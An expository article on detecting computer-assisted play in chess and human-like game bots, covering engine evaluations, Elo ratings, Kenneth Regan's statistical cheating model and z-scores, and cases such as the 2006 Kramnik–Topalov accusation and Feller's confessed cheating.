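# Detecting Inhuman Play: Chess Anti-Cheating Statistics and Turing Tests for Game Bots

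## Chess engines, human judges and the idea of a capped agent

Detecting inhuman play means working out whether a person or a computer chose the moves in a game. This takes no special method when a program plays at full power, because it wins too often or reacts too fast. It is harder when the program is limited to human strength or speed, because something else must then show that it is not human. The problem matters to chess organisers because a cheat who copies a computer's moves usually wants to pass for a strong human. Designers of video-game bots have worked on the opposite problem, building programs meant to fool the people who play against them.

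Most of the vocabulary comes from chess, so chess is the place to start.

### What an engine's numbers mean

An engine is a chess program that evaluates positions and ranks the legal moves. The best known, Stockfish, is free and open-source. According to its developers' FAQ, the program tries its own moves and the opponent's replies to each, scores each resulting position, and picks the move that leaves it best off against the best reply. It repeats this search, looking one half-move deeper each time. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game and usually more later, so the program drops unpromising branches early. At a depth of 50 half-moves, it follows only about 1.5 moves per position on average. According to the release notes for version 18, Stockfish can search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, and beats any human even on an old computer. Version 19 is stronger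 still.

An engine's evaluation of a position is a number, measured in pawns or hundredths of a pawn (centipawns). A value of +1.00 used to mean an advantage worth about one extra pawn. Stockfish's developers have since rescaled it so that +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong engine. Nearly all the other games at that value are draws, so the side with the advantage collects about 75% of the points. The same advantage is worth less between people, because they tend to lose small advantages. A forum thread, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, quotes the formula that Lichess, a free online chess site, uses to convert centipawns into a winning percentage. The formula gives about 59% at +100 centipawns.

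In an invented position, a black pawn has just attacked White's bishop on c4, and White considers three moves. The bishop can retreat to b3, which the engine evaluates at +0.60, retreat to e2, at +0.50, or capture the pawn on f7 with check, a sacrifice that looks brave but does not work, at −1.40. Centipawn loss is the difference in evaluation between the engine's best move and the move played, so the three moves lose 0, 10 and 200 centipawns. Move matching is cruder because it counts only how often a player chooses the engine's first choice. The retreat to b3 scores one and both other moves score zero, although the retreat to e2 is nearly as good as the best move and the sacrifice is a blunder.

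A deeper search might well reverse the order of two moves this close. Anyone who counts matches therefore has to fix the engine and the depth beforehand, as *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) does for its proposed test.

Researchers who build human-like chess programs use almost the same phrase for a different comparison. Their "move-matching accuracy" is how often a program predicts the move a human played. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, report the best figure so far, 57.1%, on 884,049 positions from fast online games. Even a program built for the purpose, and told both players' ratings, mispredicts more than four in ten human moves. One odd move is very weak evidence, so detectors have to combine many of them.

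### What a rating predicts

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, computed from game results. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A player's expected score depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. The table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), gives the stronger player an expected score of .64 for a lead of 100 points, .76 for 200 and .92 for 400. After each game, a player's rating changes by the difference between the actual and expected scores, multiplied by a constant, which is 20 for most adults rated below 2400. A favourite with a 200-point lead therefore gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat. The calculation does not use the moves, so two players can reach the same rating in completely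 different ways, which is what makes detection possible.

Regan (2023), in *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, puts adult beginners near a rating of 600, masters between 2200 and 2400, only Magnus Carlsen above 2800, and that year's Stockfish at 3544. Taken at face value, the gap of about 740 points means that a player rated 2800 would score between one and two points in a hundred games against Stockfish. That estimate is doubtful because engines get their ratings by playing other engines, and the ratings vary with the pool of opponents and the playing conditions. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for chess with altered starting positions. Stockfish's developers consider its rating on the human scale almost impossible to measure, because a human would first have to draw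 or win a handful of games against it.

Human ratings can also be inaccurate. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, cites his earlier analysis of 53,305 tournaments, in which results did not match FIDE's table of expected scores. FIDE compressed the rating scale in March 2024 to correct the mismatch. Any error in a player's rating also affects a test of whether they play too well for that rating.

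### Two ways to cap a player

A cap is a limit that designers put on an artificial player, such as less strength, slower reactions, poorer aim or fewer actions per second. Most caps limit an overall measure of performance. Stockfish's documentation describes one setting that aims for a chosen Elo rating and another, called Skill Level, that makes the program play a weaker move with a certain probability. The Elo rating is on an engine scale, so it doesn't reliably predict results against people. Both settings lower the program's results, but an engine still chooses the good moves between the weaker ones.

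Players notice. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) relays the complaint that a weakened engine will often give away a piece early on and then play like a grandmaster until the end. That is an anecdote and nobody attached a count to it, but the bishop position shows how such a thing can come about. Suppose an honest club player and a crudely weakened engine each reach the position a hundred times, with these invented frequencies:

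| Move | Centipawn loss | Club player | Weakened engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop to b3 | 0 | 50 | 88 |
| Bishop to e2 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Bishop takes f7 | 200 | 10 | 12 |

The engine and the human are equally good, each losing 24 centipawns on average. But the engine finds the best move 88 times to the human's 50, and it never makes the small, harmless inaccuracies that account for most of the human's imperfect moves.

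The designer could also cap the match rate, but averages and match counts over a whole game don't reflect the order of the moves. Turk and Polson point out that a player who is accurate in simple positions and a player whose accuracy rises in sharp ones can have the same average accuracy and match rate.

The alternative is to cap how the program reaches its result, so that it makes mistakes where people do and for similar reasons. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) uses the term "attenuation problem" for the question of whether ordinary weakening achieves this by accident. The usual way to weaken an engine is to limit how many moves ahead it searches, and there is no particular reason why a shallow search should go wrong where a person does. The paper's own program, Maia, learned from human games instead and chooses its moves without searching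 ahead. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) also covers the time a player spends on each move and the decision to resign, either of which can still distinguish a program that copies human moves from a person.

Speed works the same way. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) delayed its agent's decisions by an average of 230 milliseconds, the average reaction time of professionals in the game. Three versions of the agent then scored 11–1, 5–7 and 5–5 against professional players. An agent with a near-constant delay would match the professionals' average but would not react like a person, who is sometimes much slower than average, for instance after a surprise. The delay still seems a fair handicap.

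A cap on reaction time does not remove an agent's other advantages. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) discusses enforced reaction times and the common proposal that an agent should see only the pixels on the screen, as a human does. Even with this restriction, the paper notes, the agent can judge far more exactly than a person whether an opponent is within range of a spell.

### Three kinds of detector

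A statistical model of honest play predicts what an unaided human would probably do. Kenneth Regan's model, the main example in chess, uses a player's rating and the engine's values for the legal moves to give each move a probability. An investigator then compares these probabilities with the moves played. In the bishop position, a model might give the club player a 50% chance of finding the best move. If players of that rating find the best move 88% of the time over many comparable positions, the gap needs explaining. Such a model needs many honest games at every rating but no examples of cheating, which is an advantage because confirmed cheats are scarce.

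Its false alarms are typically players who are better than their ratings. This became a large-scale problem during the pandemic, when official ratings froze while young players kept improving. In *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, Regan (2024) describes estimating their true growth as his main scientific work since then. The cheats it typically misses are those who rarely ask for help, because one borrowed move in a forty-move game changes the match count by at most one.

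A trained classifier learns to tell human play from machine play using examples already labelled "human" or "machine". Turk and Polson describe the usual method, which is to reduce each game to a few summaries, such as average centipawn loss and the number of engine matches, and feed these to a standard learning method. This takes a lot of data. *Beyond checkmate* (2025), which compares human and AI players phase by phase, uses 166,738 games from one internet chess server.

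The labels are the weak point. A server's bot accounts are identified as bots, but secret cheats are not, so labels for cheating mostly come from players whom an earlier detector caught. A classifier trained on them may become very good at detecting the same kind of cheating but miss new kinds. The "human" label can also be wrong. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg treat the Lichess database as almost entirely genuine because the site removes cheaters. That assumption is sensible for their purpose, but it would be circular in a study testing whether the site removes them.

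A human judge needs only some experience of the game and enough time to watch or play, without a model or a data set. Judges can also use evidence that no one thought to measure, such as a pointless pause or apparent temper. But their judgments of humanness are opinions, which have their own biases. In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if an evaluator cannot tell its conversation from a person's. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that this test measures whether people think the machine behaves like a human, and that it discourages a machine from looking inhumanly clever.

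Judges also mistake humans for machines. Two years before proposing his famous test, Turing described a chess version of the imitation game in which the human was "a rather poor" player. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) interprets this version as a test of the human as much as of the machine, because concentrating under strict rules may make a person look mechanical. On this reading, a judge who mistakes a person's careful, unexpressive play for a computer's has misread the situation more than they have misread the player.

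### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a detector gives nine players a suspicion score from 0 to 10. Five are honest humans with scores of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and four are machines with scores of 4, 6, 7 and 9. The organiser flags everyone above 5.5.

That catches three of the four machines, so the test's power, the probability that it flags a player who is a computer or is using one, is 75% in this small sample. It also flags the honest player who scored 8, which makes the false-positive rate one in five. Raising the threshold to 8.5 clears the honest player but misses two more machines, so power falls to 25%. Because the scores overlap, no threshold can catch every machine without flagging an honest player.

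ROC-AUC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine a higher score than a randomly chosen human, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Four machines and five humans make 20 pairs, and the machine has the higher score in 16 of them, so the ROC-AUC is 0.80. Random guessing gives 0.50 and perfect separation gives 1.00. ROC-AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't show whether the honest player who scored 8 would be flagged.

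Power also depends on the kind of cheating being tested for. In Turk and Polson's simulations, it ranged from almost zero for subtle computer help to 0.98 for blatant help, so a single quoted value means little without knowing which kind of cheating it refers to.

The base rate is the share of players in the tested group who cheat, and it doesn't depend on the detector. In the example it is four in nine, which is unrealistically high. Regan estimates that one in 5,000 to one in 10,000 players cheat in in-person chess, and one in 50 to one in 200 online. The rarer cheating is, the more likely it is that a flagged player is innocent.

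### Borrowed moves and machines that play as themselves

In a chess cheating case, a human plays the game but takes some moves from an engine. The cheat decides when to ask for help and can ignore the answer, so most of the play may be the human's own, and investigators have to determine how much came from the engine. Cheats also want to win, which limits how well they can hide, because each good move they decline in order to look human gives up some of the advantage they cheated to get.

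In a bot contest such as the BotPrize, where judges tried to tell programs from people in a shooting game, the program chooses every action itself, so there is much more evidence to judge. But its designers have had months to prepare, and if the prize is for seeming human, they can give up as much playing strength as they like. The consequences of a mistake also differ. A person whom a contest judge takes for a bot loses little, while a chess player whom a test wrongly flags may lose a title or a career. A false-positive rate of one in five would therefore be tolerable in the contest but unacceptable in chess.

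## The 2006 world championship accusation and Kenneth Regan's statistical model

In autumn 2006 Vladimir Kramnik and Veselin Topalov played a match in Elista, Russia, to unify the two rival world chess championship titles that had existed for 13 years. Kramnik won the first two games. Topalov's team then accused him of consulting a chess engine during visits to his private bathroom, and Kramnik forfeited the fifth game in protest before agreeing to play on. On 4 October, fifteen minutes before the seventh game, Topalov's manager, Silvio Danailov, issued a press release containing what he called "coincidence statistics".

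Danailov had counted how often Kramnik played the first choice of Fritz 9, a commercial engine, once each game had left known opening theory. According to the press release in ChessBase's *Silvio Danailov accuses Kramnik of using Fritz 9* (2006), the rates were 63%, 87%, 86%, 75% and 78% in the five games actually played, and 78% overall. The release wrongly credited Kramnik with 46 moves after the opening in game three, which had only 28, and its counts add up to 76.7%, not 78%. If the true count for game three was 24 out of 28, as Regan suspects, the overall rate was 75.6%.

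The bigger problem was that nobody knew whether 76% was high. According to Goldowsky's *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international master, was among those who insisted that no valid statistical method for detecting computer help yet existed. After hearing about the forfeit, he set out to build one.

### What raw matching leaves out

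Regan began by trying to reproduce Danailov's numbers, but the release did not specify how long Fritz had spent on each move, or whether it was showing one line of play or several, which changes how the program searches. An engine also revises its first choice as it looks deeper. Regan (2026), in *Chess Research and Public Interests*, recalls wondering whether it was fair to count a move that matched at any depth. Under that rule, Fritz's first choice at 11 half-moves would count, as would the move that replaced it at 14, and everybody's match rate would go up.

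Regan used a fixed procedure, recording Fritz's evaluations at four depths from 11 to 14 half-moves. *Testing Team Topalov's Claims of Cheating at Chess* reports an 85% match rate for Kramnik in game two, very close to Danailov's 87%. But 25 of the 46 moves were basically forced. Regan calls a move forced when the next-best move would be a catastrophe, as when a player has to recapture a queen. Any grandmaster finds such moves without help. If Kramnik matched on nearly all the forced moves, he matched on about two-thirds of the other 21, and Regan thought those matches looked highly random.

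The accusation had weaker support in game three, where Regan's run gave a much lower match rate than Danailov's. Regan put the chance of any run reproducing the claimed figure at under 2%. Topalov had also matched Fritz more often than Kramnik had. Regan tentatively concluded that there was no conclusive statistical evidence of cheating, but added that this did not prove there had been no cheating. Wenner (2016), in *Ken Regan ’81*, goes further and writes that Kramnik was later proven innocent, but counting moves that match an engine's cannot prove a player innocent.

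Later that month, Danailov told a Ukrainian newspaper that Kramnik had used Fritz 10 for 80% of the time, according to ChessBase's *Danailov*. An accuser who can switch to another program after seeing the games has several chances to find one that matches the moves.

Honest games can also look very much like engine play. In *On the limits of engine analysis for cheating detection in chess* (2015), David Barnes and Julio Hernandez-Castro searched for the most extreme cases, mostly among games played before engines were strong enough to help anyone. According to a chess blogger's summary of the paper, *Automatic detection of cheating* (2015), they began by analysing 120,000 games to a depth of 8 half-moves, then searched the most suspicious ones more deeply, ending with 250 games at a depth of 22. Their match count was more sensible than Danailov's. Their software page, *A UCI-based Chess Game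 Analyser*, defines a match as a move whose evaluation equals that of the engine's first choice, so a king can take either of two equally good routes and still match.

In an 1857 game, Paul Morphy played ten perfect moves by this measure after leaving known theory. Max Weiss played 26 in a row in New York in 1889. Barnes and Hernandez-Castro concluded that the moves of a single game are unsafe even as prima facie evidence of cheating. They also found that a game has no definitive match rate, because the figure changes with search depth and can differ between identical runs when the engine uses several processor threads. Weiss's game shows that a perfect game doesn't prove a player cheated, but they picked their examples from the extreme end of a very large set of games, so it can't be used to estimate how common such games are.

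One fix is to use more games and compare each player with others of similar strength. *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* (Regan, 2013) gives average match rates that rise from 45.8% at a rating of 2000 to 57.8% at 2800. A single limit of, say, 70% would therefore let weaker players exceed the average for their rating by much more than stronger players could.

A separate limit for each rating would also fail, because the match rate depends heavily on the positions. Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal shared first place at Montreal in 1979 with 12 points each from 18 games. Tal matched the engine on 61.6% of his moves, the highest rate in the tournament, and Karpov on 49.9%, the lowest. For the positions they faced, Regan's later model predicts 56.8% for Tal and 51.0% for Karpov, although Karpov had the higher rating. Le Quang Liem matched 69.1% at the 2012 Aeroflot tournament but scored three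 and a half points out of nine. A 2700 player would match less than 47% of the time on the positions Stockfish 4 faced in a 2013 engine tournament.

### From engine values to move probabilities

In *littlewoods law* (2013), Regan says he aims to test whether a player's moves correlate "too closely" with those of strong programs. To do that, he needs to know how closely they would correlate without cheating in each position. Goldowsky compares the model to a multiple-choice exam in which each position is a question, every legal move is a possible answer, and most answers earn partial credit.

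An engine first evaluates the possible moves, up to 50 per position in Regan's 2013 data. Regan excluded the first eight moves of each training game, which players have often memorized, as well as repetitions and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.

Regan next calculates each move's centipawn loss, which he expresses in pawns as a gap, $\delta_i = v_1 - v_i$, where $v_1$ is the engine's value for the best move and $v_i$ is its value for move $i$. The retreat to e2 in the earlier bishop position has a gap of 0.10. He then scales the gaps to the state of the game, because people care less about a tenth of a pawn when one side is already far ahead. Similarly, he says, ten kronor matter more to somebody buying lunch than to somebody buying a car.

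Regan's model describes a player with two numbers. The first, $s$, is sensitivity. A lower value indicates stronger play because it magnifies small gaps between move evaluations, which makes slight inaccuracies less likely. The second, $c$, is consistency, and a higher value makes large errors rarer. Regan fits both numbers to games by players at each rating, so a player's rating is enough to determine them.

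Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, gives two formulas that turn the gaps into move probabilities. The simpler one, the log-linear form, is

$$p_i = p_1 \cdot \exp\left(-\left(\frac{\delta_i}{s}\right)^c\right)$$

and the one he uses, the double-log form, is

$$p_i = p_1^{\,\exp\left(\left(\delta_i/s\right)^c\right)}$$

In both, $p_1$ is the chance that the player plays the engine's first choice, and its value makes the probabilities of all the moves add up to 1.

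The formulas look alike but give different probabilities. Suppose $(\delta/s)^c$ is 0.7 for the second-best move. Under the log-linear form, that move is always about half as likely as the best one. Under the double-log form, its probability is roughly the square of $p_1$, so the ratio depends on the position. If the best move has a 60% chance, the second-best has about 36%, or six-tenths of that. In a position full of decent moves, where the best has only a 30% chance, the second-best has about 9%, or three-tenths of that.

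Regan prefers the double-log form because it fits real games better. The log-linear form grossly underestimates how often people play the second- and third-best moves, while the double-log form underestimates this only slightly.

Goldowsky prints some early fitted values: $s$ = 0.082 and $c$ = 0.515 at a rating of 2700, and $s$ = 0.154 and $c$ = 0.455 at 1900. With these values, if the best move has a 50% chance of being played, a move 10 centipawns worse has a chance of about 12% at 2700 and 21% at 1900.

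Regan uses Karpov to exemplify sensitivity, the ability to perceive small advantages, and Tal to exemplify consistency, the ability to survive in tactically dangerous positions. He fitted his model to both players' games at Montreal, using Stockfish 11 as the engine. The last two columns below are calculated from his fitted values and show $(\delta/s)^c$ for errors of a tenth of a pawn and one pawn. For a given $p_1$, a higher number means that the player makes that error less often.

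| | $s$ | $c$ | Slip of 0.1 pawns | Error of 1 pawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpov | 0.01558 | 0.30702 | 1.77 | 3.59 |
| Tal | 0.02623 | 0.36474 | 1.63 | 3.77 |
| Whole tournament | 0.04121 | 0.38525 | 1.41 | 3.42 |

The values of $c$ are misleading on their own. The tournament as a whole has a higher $c$ than Tal, which would make the average participant more consistent than Regan's example of a consistent player. The two parameters trade off against each other in the fitting, so they have to be interpreted together. Together they show, as expected, that Karpov was the best at avoiding small slips, Tal was the best at avoiding one-pawn errors, and the field was worse than either player at both.

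The model's only other input is how the evaluations change as the engine searches deeper. It works entirely from lists of numbers and does not represent the board or the pieces.

### The z-score

Regan explains the next step with an imaginary 1,000-sided die. For each position, he assigns every move a number of faces proportional to its probability, so a move with a 55% chance gets 550 faces. He then rolls the die once. An honest player's game should look like a series of such rolls.

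Let $r_t$ be the predicted chance that the player finds the engine's first choice in position $t$. This is the $p_1$ of that position. The expected number of matches over a set of games is the sum of all the $r_t$. The actual number will vary around it, and the size of the variation follows from the probabilities. A match counts as 1 and a miss as 0. The squared distance from the average is $(1-r_t)^2$ with probability $r_t$, and $r_t^2$ with probability $1-r_t$, which averages out to

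$$r_t(1-r_t)^2 + (1-r_t)\,r_t^2 = r_t(1-r_t)$$

This is the variance for one position. If the positions are independent, the variances add up, and the standard deviation of the total is the square root of their sum. The z-score is the excess of matches divided by that standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{\text{matches} - \sum_t r_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t r_t(1-r_t)}}$$

Suppose the model predicts a 55% chance of a match in each of 100 positions. The expected count is 55 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{100 \times 0.55 \times 0.45}$, or about 4.97. A player with 68 matches is 13 above expectation, which gives a z-score of about 2.6. At the same rate over 300 positions, the player would have 204 matches. The excess would grow to 39 but the standard deviation only to 8.62, so z would rise to about 4.5.

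The match rate is 68% in both cases, but an honest player would do this well about once in 200 tries in the first case and once in 300,000 in the second. These odds come from the bell curve, which describes the sum of many small chance events. Regan is comfortable using the curve for about 50 positions or more. The z-score is an aggregate statistic, so shuffling the positions doesn't change it.

The independence assumption is false, as Regan admits. A player who settles on a good plan at move 20 may play the next four moves almost automatically, so all four will match the engine's choices or miss them together. The total number of matches therefore varies more than it would if the moves were independent, so the formula makes the standard deviation too small and the z-score too large. Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, compares the problem to insuring houses against floods.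 Insuring a hundred houses in one valley is much riskier than insuring a hundred scattered ones, even if each house has the same chance of flooding.

Chess moves are more like the scattered houses, because the dependence between them fades quickly within a game and Regan removes the shared opening moves that could link one game to another. To correct for the dependence that remains, he lowers z by 10 to 15%. He found that amount by drawing random sets of 4, 9 and 16 games from his data millions of times and checking how widely the scores spread. In the example, z falls from 4.5 to between 3.8 and 4.1, which shortens the odds about tenfold, to around one in 30,000.

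Regan runs two tests besides match counting. One also counts moves equal in value to the engine's first choice, because 8 to 10% of positions have more than one best move. The other compares the player's average loss with the loss the model predicts.

The case of the French grandmaster Sébastien Feller shows why match counting should be used alongside other tests. Feller played nine games at the 2010 Chess Olympiad, and Cyril Marzolo confessed in 2012 to cheating on most of the moves in four of them. On those 71 moves, Regan's model predicted a match rate of 60.1%, and the actual rate was 71.8%. This gives a z-score of only 2.18, which roughly one honest player in 70 would reach. The average-loss test gave a z-score of 3.37. Regan mentions a rumour that the engine was Firebird, but he had counted matches with Rybka, and different engines often prefer different moves of nearly the same quality.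 The average-loss test is less affected by this because a good move has a small loss whichever engine suggested it.

In Feller's other five games, the match rate was below the prediction. Only the confession identified the four games to test. Without it, an investigator who picked the four games with the highest match rates out of the nine would be cherry-picking the evidence.

### Intrinsic Performance Ratings

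Regan can also use the model in reverse, to estimate a rating from a player's moves. He finds the $s$ and $c$ that best reproduce the player's matches and losses, and the rating that corresponds to those values is the Intrinsic Performance Rating (IPR). It measures the quality of the moves, regardless of the results of the games.

Feller's 71 moves had an IPR of 3240, far above any human rating, while his other five games had an IPR of 2547. IPRs are very imprecise, however. For Montreal, Regan gives Karpov 2625 plus or minus 155 and Tal 2730 plus or minus 185. This reverses the order of their official ratings, which were 2705 and 2615, but the error bars are too wide to tell who played better. The IPR for the whole tournament, which is based on many more moves, is 2575 plus or minus 50.

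Honest players also produce some surprising IPRs. Regan's 2013 list has José Raúl Capablanca at 2936 for a tournament in 1927, when no engine existed. Bobby Fischer is listed at 2921 over his three qualifying matches in 1971 and at 2650 in the world championship match a year later. Morphy, despite his perfect moves, has an IPR of 2344 over his 59 most important games, which illustrates how hard it is to judge a player from one brilliant game.

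Regan told Goldowsky that the IPR "does not have forensic standing". The IPR is easy to explain to a journalist or an arbiter, but Regan vouches for the z-score instead.

### Checking the model on honest players

Regan calls the model safe if the z-scores of honest players follow the bell curve, or at least if high scores are no more common than the curve predicts. He calls it sensitive if cheaters get high scores.

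Regan checks the model's safety partly with what he calls "Frankenstein players", made by pooling games by different people at random. A computer can create millions of them. If far more than one in 741 scored above 3, the model would overstate how unlikely such scores are. But games by several people may be more independent of one another than games by one person, who brings the same habits and form to a whole tournament, so Frankenstein players could make the model look safer than it is. Regan therefore also checks the distribution of scores in large real tournaments. According to Wenner, Regan's software covered more than 31,000 player-performances in 2015 alone, each being one player's moves over a tournament.

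Those checks assume that nearly everyone in the tournaments was honest. That seems reasonable for in-person chess, and a few undetected cheats would mostly lead Regan to make his test more lenient.

The model's sensitivity is much harder to establish, because so few cheats have been confirmed in in-person chess. Individual cases such as Feller's exist, but not all are encouraging. There is therefore far stronger evidence that the model avoids flagging honest players than that it detects cheats.

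### How high is high enough?

FIDE and the Association of Chess Professionals set up a joint anti-cheating committee in 2013 that included Regan. He proposed three uses for the z-score. A score of 3 or more could prompt arbiters to watch a player more closely during a tournament. It could also meaningfully support other evidence, such as suspicious behaviour. A score would have to exceed 5 to count as evidence of cheating on its own, though he was willing to consider a threshold of 4.75 or 4.5.

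Regan presented the choice among scores of 4.5, 4.75 and 5 to the committee as a question of how often the chess world could tolerate a mistake. He counted about 1,000 player-performances a week in The Week in Chess, an online archive of tournament games. At that rate, chance alone would produce a score of 4.5 about once in six years, 4.75 once in 20 years and 5 once in 60.

The lower threshold for cases with supporting evidence rests on the same counting of coincidences. In 2022 Regan gave the example of a player with a z-score of 4 whom an arbiter also catches carrying a phone. A score that high occurs by chance once in 31,574 performances, and fewer than 500 honest players a year carry a phone during a game, so almost no honest player would do both. He extends the argument down to a score of 2.5. The argument fails when the second fact has nothing to do with cheating. Green sneakers are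 also rare, but an investigator who counts them is picking out an oddity after the event.

Borislav Ivanov, a Bulgarian player rated barely 2200, scored six out of nine at a tournament in Croatia in December 2012 and beat four grandmasters. Amateurs posted match counts online, but these did not persuade the Bulgarian federation to act. Regan's analysis gave a z-score of 5.09. In late 2013 two tournaments disqualified Ivanov after he refused to let officials inspect his shoes, and the federation suspended him for four months. Under Regan's proposal the z-score alone would have been enough, but the federation had both the z-score and Ivanov's refusal to consider.

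Regan's thresholds were proposals to a committee, not FIDE rules. FIDE adopted guidelines in 2014 that brought metal detectors and security cameras to tournaments. According to Wenner, at the end of 2016 it had not yet decided on a formal protocol for punishing cheats.

In 2024 Regan still listed the required level of confidence among the "fraught issues" of his field. The Court of Arbitration for Sport tends to favour a standard called "comfortable satisfaction", which is stricter than the balance of probability but looser than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The court attaches no number to this standard, but Regan interprets it as 99 to 99.9% confidence that the player cheated. That confidence differs from the odds for a z-score because it also depends on the base rate of cheating and on how many players the test covers. He thinks a z-score of 5 is still enough for in-person chess after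 allowing for both.

### The model in 2026

The model in Regan's April 2026 talk has the same basic structure. It still derives player parameters from a rating, assigns each legal move a probability, and treats the player's choice as a random draw from those probabilities. It produces an IPR and three z-scores, which cover first-choice matches, matches that include equally good moves, and average loss. Regan criticizes the log-linear form more bluntly than before, saying that it is ubiquitous in AI but does not work for chess.

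The main addition since 2013 is a third player parameter, $h$, which he calls "heave" or "nudge". In the basic formula the engine's first choice is always the likeliest move, even for a beginner. But some moves look attractive for the first few half-moves of a search and turn out badly later. A person who doesn't look far enough ahead may well prefer such a move to the best one. Regan measures this temptation by following how a move's value changes with search depth, and writes it as $\rho_i$. Where the basic formula has $(\delta_i/s)^c$, the current one has

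$$\left(\frac{\delta_i - h\rho_i}{s}\right)^c$$

Regan reported in 2024 that including $\rho_i$ leads the model to predict an inferior move as the most likely choice in about 15% of positions and improves its predictions by two to three percentage points.

The parameter $h$ has given him a lot of trouble. In *stopped watches and data analytics* (2017), he reported that the expanded model fitted the data 5 to 50 times more sharply than the old one. But it also concentrated probability on some moves and gave almost none to others, including moves that people had played. That made it unsuitable for a cheating test, because an honest player who chose one of those "impossible" moves would badly distort the calculations. By 2024 he had replaced $h$ with a different parameter. The 2026 version brings $h$ back but keeps it, in his words, "tightly clamped".

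Regan trained his model on in-person games played at slow time controls between 2010 and 2019. In each game, both players were rated close to the same level, with levels set every 25 points from 1025 to 2825. FIDE compressed the rating scale in 2024, so a rating no longer represents quite the same strength. Regan is now retraining the model on games played since January 2025, using the range from 1400 to 2825.

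Regan first meant to compare whole distributions of moves, using measures such as fidelity, but he realised that the results would be hard to explain and returned to the mathematics of dice, which dates from around 1800. In 2022 he said that he had accepted lower sensitivity and weaker predictions in return for a model that he could explain and that would not break easily, and he described neural methods as brittle. This trade-off is sensible for evidence that an arbitration panel has to follow, although a more sensitive model would presumably catch some cheats that his misses.

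## How human and computer move choices differ when strength is set aside

Regan's z-scores measure how good a player's moves are compared with what the player's rating predicts. A computer might also have a recognisable style, preferring different moves from a human even when both play equally well. In *Computer and Human Preference Divergences at Chess*, Regan (2014) asked a conference of economists, as an open question, whether anyone could tell the two styles apart and how much that would add to a cheating test. Most of the evidence comes from a study he published the same year with two colleagues.

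### Three collections of games

*Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) compared more than 3.5 million moves from games played by humans, by computers, and by humans working with computers. The human games came from 208 tournaments held between 2010 and 2012, mostly invitational events for strong players, and supplied 701,619 usable moves. The computer games came from CEGT, a group that tests engines against each other at the slow pace of human championship chess. The mixed games came from eight "freestyle" tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, in which players could consult as many engines as they liked but a human made the final decision on every move.

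The study measured error by centipawn loss. Four engines calculated it for the human games, so a quirk of one program would have been visible. Regan and colleagues then averaged the errors at each level of advantage and calculated the share of points players went on to score from those positions.

The engines in this study were much stronger than nearly all the humans, so any difference between the two groups could reflect strength rather than style. Regan and colleagues partly addressed this by checking whether a pattern differed between humans rated above 2700 and those rated below 2300. They did not weaken an engine to human level, so what follows about weakened engines is inference.

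### Errors grow with the advantage

Players rated near 2200 lose an average of about 0.1 pawns per move when the position is level, 0.2 when they are 1.1 pawns ahead, and 0.3 when they are 1.1 pawns behind. These figures are from *Daniel Kahneman, 1934–2024* (2024), in which Regan returned to the effect after the death of Kahneman, who studied how people make decisions. For players rated near 1400 and near 2600, Regan found that errors were of different sizes but grew with the lead or deficit in much the same straight-line way.

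The 2014 study found that the growth in error hardly depends on the human players' skill. In computer games the growth was about half as strong, and a computer's error hardly grew at all when it was ahead.

Regan's explanation is that people perceive the difference between two moves relative to the advantage already on the board, which is why his model scales those differences. Stedile, a Princeton student, offered a rival explanation in 2013, arguing that the players are taking sensible risks. An error lowers a player's expected score most when the game is close. On the curve that Regan and colleagues fitted to human results, losing half a pawn from a level position lowers the expected score by about 9 percentage points, compared with about 4 from a three-pawn lead. A player who is well ahead or well behind therefore has less to lose from riskier moves, many of which a strong engine will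 score as errors.

The two explanations make different predictions when one player has a much higher rating. A 150-point rating advantage is worth about one pawn on Stockfish's scale, so the players' chances are about even when the weaker player is about a pawn ahead. If players were managing risk, the weaker player's errors would be smallest at that point. Instead, they were smallest when the engine's evaluation was zero, regardless of the opponent.

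This counts against risk management but does not establish the perceptual explanation. In 2024 Regan raised a third possibility, that an engine's values vary more from move to move when one side is well ahead. That would also put the smallest errors at zero, regardless of ratings. He also mentioned a complication that *Four Data Science Curveballs* (Regan, 2016) calls a "firewall at zero". A player who is slightly ahead can often still force a draw after a mistake, while a player who is slightly behind lacks that protection. Among players rated 2600 to 2850, one engine found 28 large errors in 9,168 positions valued at exactly zero, but only 2 in 4,283 positions where the player to move was up to a tenth of a pawn ahead.

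This pattern might help detect a weakened engine. A program that plays a worse move with a fixed probability will do so just as often when it is three pawns ahead as when the game is level. Its errors should therefore grow less than a human's as its lead grows, unless Regan's third possibility accounts for most of the growth, in which case the engine's errors would grow too. A reader of the 2024 article asked for the same graphs for engines. Regan agreed it would be a nice topic, but said it was unclear whether and how to "step down" the engines to the players' level.

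### The disadvantage of having to move

In positions with the same engine value, humans scored 2 to 3 percentage points less when it was their turn than when it was the opponent's. The gap appeared at almost every level of advantage, was slightly larger for weaker players, and did not depend much on whether the opponent was stronger or weaker. It was nearly absent in games played by computers.

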